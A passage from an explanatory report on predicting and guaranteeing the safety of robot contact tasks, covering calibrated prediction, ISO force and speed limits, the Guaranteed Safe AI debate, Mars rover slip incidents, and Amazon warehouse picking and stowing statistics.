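All three look equally good on average, but the single margin covered too much during contact and too little during free motion, where it missed almost a quarter of the marble's movements.

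Better calibration also improved the plans. Across six sections of the maze, with 30 runs in each, the planner reached the goal in about 91% of runs with CaPTURe and 73% with uncalibrated particles. With CaPTURe, the arm inserted the peg from 39 of 50 starting positions, compared with 24 for the next-best methods and 7 for uncalibrated particles.

Good coverage did not ensure that the robot reached its goal. A variant of CaPTURe that measured the distance to the nearest particle also met the 90% coverage target, but its irregular prediction regions made planning harder. In the central section of the maze, it reached the goal in only 7% of runs and ran out of time in the rest.

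The coverage guarantee also applies to only one step. Later steps start from predicted states, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration data. With CaPTURe, the marble still fell into a pit in 16 of the 180 runs, including 8 of 30 in the hardest section. For a fixed plan, a team could extend the guarantee to every step by treating each complete run as one trial and recording its largest error, but each trial would take much longer.

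CaPTURe also requires the exact current state and a correct map of the walls. Each maze section required about 124,000 to 165,000 calibration steps. At a tenth of a second per step, 147,000 steps take about four hours, not counting the time a real robot would need to reset the marble. Both tasks involve contact with fixed surfaces, so they do not test predictions about a box that can fall or a jar that can move.

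### Limits on speed, force and distance

Some safety rules do not depend on predicting what an object will do. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers limits on speed, force and the distance between robots and people.

A separation limit uses the same stopping calculation as the gripper example. In the worst case, the arm takes 0.10 seconds to react and 0.26 seconds to brake, and travels 12 cm. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 58 cm in that time. The arm therefore has to begin stopping when the person is about 70 cm away, plus an allowance for sensor error. The rule works without predicting where the person intends to go, but it assumes that the sensor detects them and that they move no faster than 1.6 m/s.

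When the robot has to work closer than this, a speed limit reduces the energy of a collision. A 5 kg mass moving at 0.25 m/s has a kinetic energy of

½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 joules

This is about as much energy as the 1 kg wooden box gains by falling 1.6 cm. The arm can do more harm if its motors keep pushing after contact. Pushing with 100 newtons over one centimetre adds another joule, and a hand trapped against the shelf cannot move away, so the robot also needs a force limit.

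These limits apply to the robot, while the hazard may come from what it carries:

- *Hot.* A cup of coffee moving at 0.25 m/s can still scald someone if it spills.
- *Sharp.* A force of 10 newtons spread over a square centimetre of fingertip is a firm press. The same force on a knife point with an area of 0.1 square millimetres produces 1,000 times the pressure.
- *Unstable.* If the wooden box slips from the gripper and falls one metre, it lands at 4.4 m/s with 9.8 joules, about 60 times the energy of the slow-moving mass.

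A force limit can sometimes protect the object as well. If the weight of the box is in the middle, a slow push at a height of 9.5 cm must reach about 5.2 newtons to tip it, so a robot that never pushes harder than 5 newtons cannot tip it at that height, whatever the friction. If friction is higher than expected, the box stays where it is. The designer still needs to know where the weight sits, because moving it 1 cm towards the far edge reduces the tipping force to 4.1 newtons. The 10-newton limit in the earlier placing skill would be too high in either case.

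### Can anyone prove a physical outcome?

Some researchers want to extend guarantees from single hazards to everything an AI system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for this. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

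The group wants the world model to include its own uncertainty, both where probabilities are known and where nobody can assign them reliably (*Knightian* uncertainty). The model could include a set of possible movements for a person near the robot, and the plan would have to be safe for every one. The separation limit is a simple version of this.

They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and would include most of the video models described earlier. Level 3 requires experts to examine the model fully, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Ordinary rigid-body software does not reach level 4 just because it uses physical equations. A proof based on any of the six impact models from the earlier drop tests could miss the outcome that occurs.

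Critics argue that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that descriptions of the physical world are always approximate. Verifying a Mars lander's software, for example, does not prove that the lander will land safely. The description also needs accurate starting conditions, and someone has to establish that the real machine matches it. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects similarly to proposals that depend on modelling human biology, which it describes as far beyond current science. The talk supports using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

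Household objects are much simpler than human biology, but predicting what will happen to them still requires knowing their starting state, as with the falling phone and the closed box. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough without facts about that state. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown.

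They also offer a simple way to account for errors in the model. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This guarantee weakens quickly when the steps are short. A robot that receives 250 commands a second takes 1,250 steps in a five-second placement. With ε at 0.1%, the formula guarantees only a 29% chance of safety. Guaranteeing 99% would require an ε of about 8 in a million. If each step is a whole skill, a four-skill plan reaches 99% with an ε of 0.25%. Typed skills make the calculation more useful, but the team has to show that the model of a whole skill, including all its contacts, is wrong no more than once in 400 uses.

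Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need good predictions, so sufficiently accurate models should be possible. This is little help with a kitchen robot, which can cause an accident without predicting anything well. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

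Supporters of formal methods add that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify, and that a proof does not have to simulate every detail. For example, to fall over, the wooden box has to rotate until its centre of mass is above one of its bottom edges, which raises the centre of mass by 0.8 cm and takes about 0.08 joules. If the box is sliding freely on a level table at less than 0.4 m/s, it has too little energy to do this, even if it catches on a raised joint. The proof needs no friction coefficient or model of the impact, but it does not apply if the finger is still pushing, because the finger can supply the missing energy.

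According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, accurate prediction alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates. A guarantee about pushing the box therefore also has to cover the camera that locates the box and the arm that carries out the command.

Later work has moved partly away from physical systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed when it began. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme would broaden from controlling physical systems to building tools for checking software, hardware and other kinds of reasoning. He gave the speed of AI progress as the main reason for the change, and said that information technology provides faster feedback. His leading idea for a demonstration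 was a formally verified firewall.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan keeps physical control systems in scope but focuses first on cybersecurity. Success in cybersecurity would not show whether a model of physical contact can be accurate enough. Ammann also says that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully.

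The programme also plans to check, while a system is running, whether new observations agree with the system's model. If a robot's model predicts that the box will slide upright and a camera shows it tilting by 5 degrees, the robot can stop pushing. The box is still well short of its balance point, so it may rock back. The same warning would come too late if a glass jar were already falling off the table.

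## What field records from navigating and picking robots show

Outside the laboratory, robots meet conditions that their tests and proofs did not include. Some of the most detailed records of what happens then come from Mars rovers and Amazon's warehouse arms. The rover records show how hard it is to predict unfamiliar ground, and the warehouse records, which cover hundreds of thousands of attempts, show how often contact goes wrong.

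### What navigation adds to the problem

Suppose the arm that holds the wooden box stands on a wheeled base and has to take the box to another room. The wheels push against the floor through friction, so driving also depends on contact. *Slip* measures how much of the commanded motion is lost:

slip = (commanded distance − actual distance) / commanded distance

A vehicle with a slip of 1, or 100%, is completely stuck, according to *Predict the Rover Mobility over Soft Terrain using Articulated Wheeled Bevameter* (2022). A negative value means it is moving faster than commanded. If a robot judges its position only by counting wheel turns, a slip of 10% leaves it 50 cm short after a 5 m drive.

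The robot also has to drive onto ground it has seen only from a distance. A robot in a corridor can't see round the next corner, whereas an arm at a table can usually photograph its workspace before it moves. A latched door and a locked one can also look the same to a camera, and a door with a spring may swing back into the box when the robot lets go.

People are harder to predict because they react to the robot. If a robot expects a person to walk straight on and steers left to pass, the person may see it coming and step to the same side, so the robot's own movement makes a reasonable prediction wrong. Recordings of people near a slow robot may also be a poor guide to how they will move around a faster one. A Mars rover encounters no doors or people, so its records are mainly useful for testing predictions about the ground.

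### Predicting slip from slope and soil

In *Learning to Predict Slip for Ground Robots*, Angelova, Matthies and colleagues trained software to predict slip before a vehicle reaches a patch of ground. The vehicle photographs the patch with stereo cameras. As it drives across, it measures its actual movement with *visual odometry*, which tracks fixed points from one image to the next. From these data, the software learns how slip varies with slope and soil.

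Their method splits the prediction into two parts, identifying the soil and predicting the slip on it:

expected slip = Σ P(soil type | appearance) × (expected slip on that soil at this slope)

Suppose the ground in an image has a 70% chance of being firm soil and a 30% chance of being loose sand. At this slope, the rover would slip 10% on the soil and 80% on the sand. The expected slip is 31%, which is wrong for both surfaces, just as the average of an upright box and a toppled one matches neither position.

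The study tested only the second part, with the soil type already known. The error was about 15% on soil, sand, gravel and asphalt, about the same as the error in measuring slip. Some of the variation comes from details such as a rock under one wheel, which can increase or reduce its grip. *Learning and prediction of slip from visual information* covers the full method, including soil identification, and gives a final error of about 20%. Its terrains included woodchips, so misidentified soil may not explain all of the difference.

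Cameras see only the surface. Cunningham (2017), in *Improving Prediction of Traversability for Planetary Rovers Using Thermal Imaging*, therefore added *thermal inertia*, a measure of how slowly the ground warms and cools:

thermal inertia = √(*k* × ρ × *c*)

Here *k* is how well the ground conducts heat, ρ is its density and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree. Loose sand generally has a low thermal inertia and bedrock a high one, so night-time temperatures can help show what the ground is like a few centimetres down. In *Improving Slip Prediction on Mars Using Thermal Inertia Measurements*, Cunningham, Nesnas and Whittaker (2017) used separate models for sand with high and low thermal inertia, which reduced the slip-prediction error on data from the Curiosity rover by 26%.

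### Predictions and measured slip on Mars

A satellite can measure slope and thermal inertia before a rover arrives. In *Slip Prediction for Planetary Rover Traversability Assessment Using Orbital Imagery*, Hedrick and Ono matched such measurements with 5,323 slip checks made by the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and trained a classifier to predict whether slip would exceed 30%. The table shows the classifier's results on Spirit's data.

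| | Predicted high slip | Predicted low slip |
|---|---|---|
| Measured slip above 30% | 267 | 206 |
| Measured slip up to 30% | 443 | 1,157 |

The classifier caught 56% of the high-slip points and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. Of the points it passed as safe, 15% had high slip, compared with 23% of all points. The classifier was also trained on Spirit's data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ground.

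The satellite data are also coarse. Each thermal measurement covers a square 100 m across, while the sand ripple that trapped Opportunity was 2.5 m wide. The classifier could identify a region as loose, but it couldn't detect that ripple.

The slip checks also come from an unrepresentative sample of the driving. The rovers recorded slip only while visual odometry was running, and operators could not always use it because it slowed the rovers down. Cunningham adds that operators avoid ground that looks hazardous, which leaves few measurements from weak soil. The models therefore have the least data about the ground where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

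### Opportunity in a sand ripple

On 26 April 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity had covered nearly 40 m of a planned 90 m drive when its wheels began to slip, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). The wheels dug in up to their hubs, and *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), from NASA's JPL, puts the depth at more than 10 cm. Freeing the rover took more than five weeks of planning, testing and closely watched driving. In eight drives during May, it advanced 26 cm while its wheels turned far enough to cover 46 m (a slip of 99.4%), based on distances in a NASA/JPL caption.

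The team then drove in short steps with a limit on slip. In June, Opportunity tried to drive a 25 cm arc but moved only 17.1 cm, Mars Daily reported. The 32% slip exceeded the team's 30% limit, so the rover did not drive the second arc. This check measures slip instead of predicting it. It works because a rover can usually stop on sand without making its position worse, and because a 25 cm step limits the damage from one bad prediction.

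Opportunity got partly stuck in another ripple in May 2006. JPL's *Opportunity Rolls Free Again (Left Front Wheel)* (2006) shows that it was free within two weeks.

### Spirit's last drive

In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a thin crust on the side of a shallow crater and sank into the soft sand underneath (Arvidson and Bell, 2010, *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*). Hedrick and Ono note that a layer of darker volcanic sand had hidden the weak soils from the people planning the route. The rover was also dragging its right front wheel, which no longer turned. By 6 May, two weeks of attempts to drive out had partly buried the other wheels, according to JPL's *Mars and Earth Activities Aim to Get Spirit Rolling Again* (2009).

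The team stopped driving for months and recreated the site on Earth. In October, according to JPL's *Team Runs Operational Test to Prepare for Extracting Spirit*, the operators rehearsed the escape for five days using only data sent back by the test rover. The first real attempt, on 16 November, made no progress. In Student Life's *Mars rover on its last wheels* (2009), Arvidson describes the difficulties: the rover had rolled about 12 degrees, a rock was pressing against its underside, and more rocks might be buried among the wheels.

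A second wheel on Spirit failed on 28 November, according to JPL's *Just a Few More Approaches to Try for Extrication* (2010). On 26 December, the team commanded five steps, each with enough wheel rotation to cover 10 m on firm ground. Mars Daily's *Minimal Progress In Recent Extraction Drives* reports that the rover barely moved and stopped during the fifth step because it was sinking too far. In January 2010, NASA's *Mission News* (2010) announced that Spirit would become a stationary research platform.

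Cunningham's simulations suggest that a thermal camera could have revealed a thin crust over deep sand at most times of day. That might have kept Spirit off the crust, but it would not have helped to predict the results of the escape attempts. By then, the results depended on the tilt, the failed wheels, the rock and whatever else lay in the sand. When the team rebuilt the site, it could copy only the conditions it knew about.

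Even a long drive gives only a rough estimate of how often such rare events happen. Hedrick and Ono put Opportunity's total route at 45.16 km. If Opportunity got stuck only twice, it averaged once every 23 km. Assuming the two events were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from once every 6 km to once every 190 km.

### Picking packages from a pile

Warehouse arms produce much larger numbers, because a failed pick usually costs only a few seconds. Amazon's Robin arms use suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots. They had handled over 2 billion packages by the time of Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*. A longer paper by much the same group, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*,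 explains how the software chooses each pick:

1. It outlines the visible packages using colour and depth images.
2. It generates candidate picks, each with a contact point, an angle and a set of suction cups to switch on.
3. A model estimates each candidate's chance of success from features such as the package's height, how flat its surface is and how well the cups line up with it.
4. The software works down the ranking and carries out the first pick that the arm can make without a collision.

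The model learned from about 395,000 earlier picks. On new picks near the centre of a package, the model scored a successful pick higher than a failed one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model given only the package's appearance did so 57% of the time.

Amazon then compared several ranking methods across its fleet, using each for over a million picks. The table shows the four that picked near the centre of the package.

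| How the software ranked packages | Failed picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest package first | 89,866 | 92.24% |
| Least covered first, then highest | 89,378 | 92.28% |
| Least covered first, then predicted success | 83,535 | 92.78% |
| Predicted success only | 72,789 | 93.73% |

Choosing picks by predicted success alone led to about 19% fewer failures than the better of the two methods that did not use it. If the picks are independent, the margin of error on each rate is about 0.05 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gain. The planner's tendency to select optimistic predictions cannot inflate the result, because the test counted actual outcomes for the chosen packages.

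A prediction can be good enough to rank the options without showing how likely the best one is to fail. The same is true when policies are compared in simulation.

The success rate also depends on the conditions. Closely related versions of the method succeeded in 98% of picks in production, 96.2% in a smaller comparison and 92.8% in the fleet test above. Even at 98%, a fleet that attempts 5 million picks a day would fail at 100,000 of them.

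Li and colleagues divide the failures into three types: the software finds no usable pick, the arm drops the package, or the arm lifts more than one package. They do not give a count for each type. They traced a sizeable share of the model's mistakes to hardware faults such as worn suction cups. The model had no input for cup wear or for how the weight is spread inside a package. They plan to use the model to monitor the robots, since an arm that fails more often than predicted may need repair.

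### Stowing items in fabric bins

Putting an item into a crowded bin involves more contact than lifting one from a pile. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that does this in tall fabric shelves, where elastic bands across each bin stop the contents from falling out. One arm pulls the bands aside. Another pushes the contents to one side with a thin metal plank if necessary, then feeds the new item into the bin from between two small conveyor belts.

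The robot chooses among five fixed behaviours, which resemble typed skills. Two place the item in free space, and three sweep the contents aside first. People checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Behaviour | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed, item kept in the gripper | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert into free space | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Sweep, then insert | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
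| All | 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The defects include 3,767 cases in which something fell to the floor and 244 in which the robot damaged an item. Most of the others could cause trouble later, such as an item hanging out of its bin. Sweeping was almost three times as likely to cause a defect as inserting into free space. But the robot uses sweeps in fuller bins, so the extra contact from sweeping may not explain the whole difference.

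Before a sweep, the software predicts how much space the plank can create. The robot then measures the actual space by pushing the plank until the contents resist. Predictions from images alone were too low by 36 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. If the robot had already felt the contents during an earlier stow, the average error almost disappeared, but the standard deviation fell only to 34 mm. If these remaining errors follow a bell curve, the predicted space has to be about 56 mm wider than the item for the item to fit 95% of the time, which would waste a lot of shelf space.

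### Choosing between speed and risk

Amazon also tested a version of the stowing software that uses predicted success to choose what to do next. It estimates how each option would change the number of items stowed per hour:

expected rate = P × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − P) × N/(T + t₀)

P is the predicted chance of success, N is the number of items stowed so far and T is the time taken. The attempt will last t₁ if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails.

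Suppose the robot has stowed 224 items in the past hour, its average in the trial. At the average times and success rates from the 100,000 attempts, inserting an item into free space raises the expected rate to 224.2 an hour, while a sweep lowers it to 223.7. Swapping the shelf for another takes about six seconds and lowers the rate to 223.6. An average sweep is therefore barely better than swapping shelves, and the new shelf may also have emptier bins. The robot gains by sweeping only when the chance of success is good, so it needs a prediction for each attempt.

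In a separate comparison, this method raised the rate from 307.6 to 326 items an hour. The earlier method, which the robot used for the 100,000 attempts, ranked behaviours by their past success rates.

The formula accounts for lost time but not harm. Attempts to insert an item into free space took 18.2 seconds on average when they failed and the robot kept hold of the item, and 10.2 seconds when they ended in a defect. By speed alone, dropping the item would therefore count as the better failure. Amazon handles some hazards with separate rules, such as a ban on putting heavy items high up.

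A planner that always picks the safest option collects no data on how the others turn out. Hudson and colleagues address this by having the stowing robot relax its margins or choose a behaviour at random in up to 5% of cases. The extra failures are tolerable in a warehouse, but the rover teams could not do the same, because nobody would drive a rover into soft sand to improve a slip model.

### Causes of failure in the field and in the laboratory

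The table sorts reported causes of failure into three groups. The last row covers Ren and colleagues' laboratory trials of typed skills, such as inserting a plug.

| Robot | Contact | Perception | Outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rovers | Wheels slip and dig into sand | A crust hides soft ground | Failed wheels; a rock under the body |
| Package picking | The arm drops a package | The weight inside is invisible | Worn suction cups |
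| Stowing | Items catch on bands or on each other | The bin's lip hides part of an item | Soft items bend in ways the sensors miss |
| Laboratory skills | The grip shifts or releases at the wrong moment | The socket leaves the camera's view | The robot overheats and disconnects |

Contact contributes to failures in every row, but it is rarely the only cause. In one stowing attempt, a plastic package lay partly hidden behind the lip of the bin. The software overestimated the space, and the package's wavy surface then jammed the other items against the plank. Researchers could fairly classify this as a perception failure or a contact failure, so percentages from studies with different classification rules are hard to compare.

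The stowing trial has the clearest figures for individual causes. The elastic bands did not open fully in 4.8% of attempts, and this accounted for 19% of the dropped items. A trapped band can act like a slingshot and throw the item back out. More than a quarter of the damage happened when an item hit the floor, 14% when the robot bent a book while inserting it, and 10% when the gripper crushed a light box. The gripper always squeezed with 80 newtons, so a lower force for light items might prevent much of the crushing.

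Wear is more prominent in the field than in most laboratory trials, since a short trial can begin with new suction cups and six working wheels. Spirit's mission was planned for three months, but the rover had been on Mars for over five years when it got stuck. Wear also appears in the laboratory when teams repeat an action thousands of times, as with the polished plastic plates at MIT. A forward model that fitted the robot when it was new may not fit it after a year of work.

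### What the records leave out

Operators decide which results to publish. Amazon employees wrote both of the warehouse studies with detailed results, and outsiders cannot inspect the individual attempts behind those results. NASA reported Spirit's difficulties as they happened, but a company has less reason to describe a failed deployment. Published success rates may therefore come mainly from systems that worked well enough to stay in use.

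Operators also choose the tasks. The stowing robot's designers aimed for it to handle 80% of the warehouse's items, and a person removes liquids and damaged goods before they reach it. The robot then attempts only the combinations of item and bin that its software predicts will work. The 85.9% success rate covers only these selected attempts, so a household robot given any object in the kitchen would probably do worse.

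Near misses often go uncounted. The bands failed to open fully in about 4,800 of the 100,000 stowing attempts, and 60% of those attempts still succeeded. That makes about 2,900 successes with a known fault, compared with 3,767 cases in which something fell. These near misses are known only because the robot can detect a trapped band. An attempt in which the item brushes the edge of the bin and still drops in looks like any other success.

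The stowing outcomes also describe only what happened to the items, and no category covers contact with a person. People load the system at a separate station, and conveyors carry the items to the arms, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a person reaches towards a shelf while a robot is stowing an item there.
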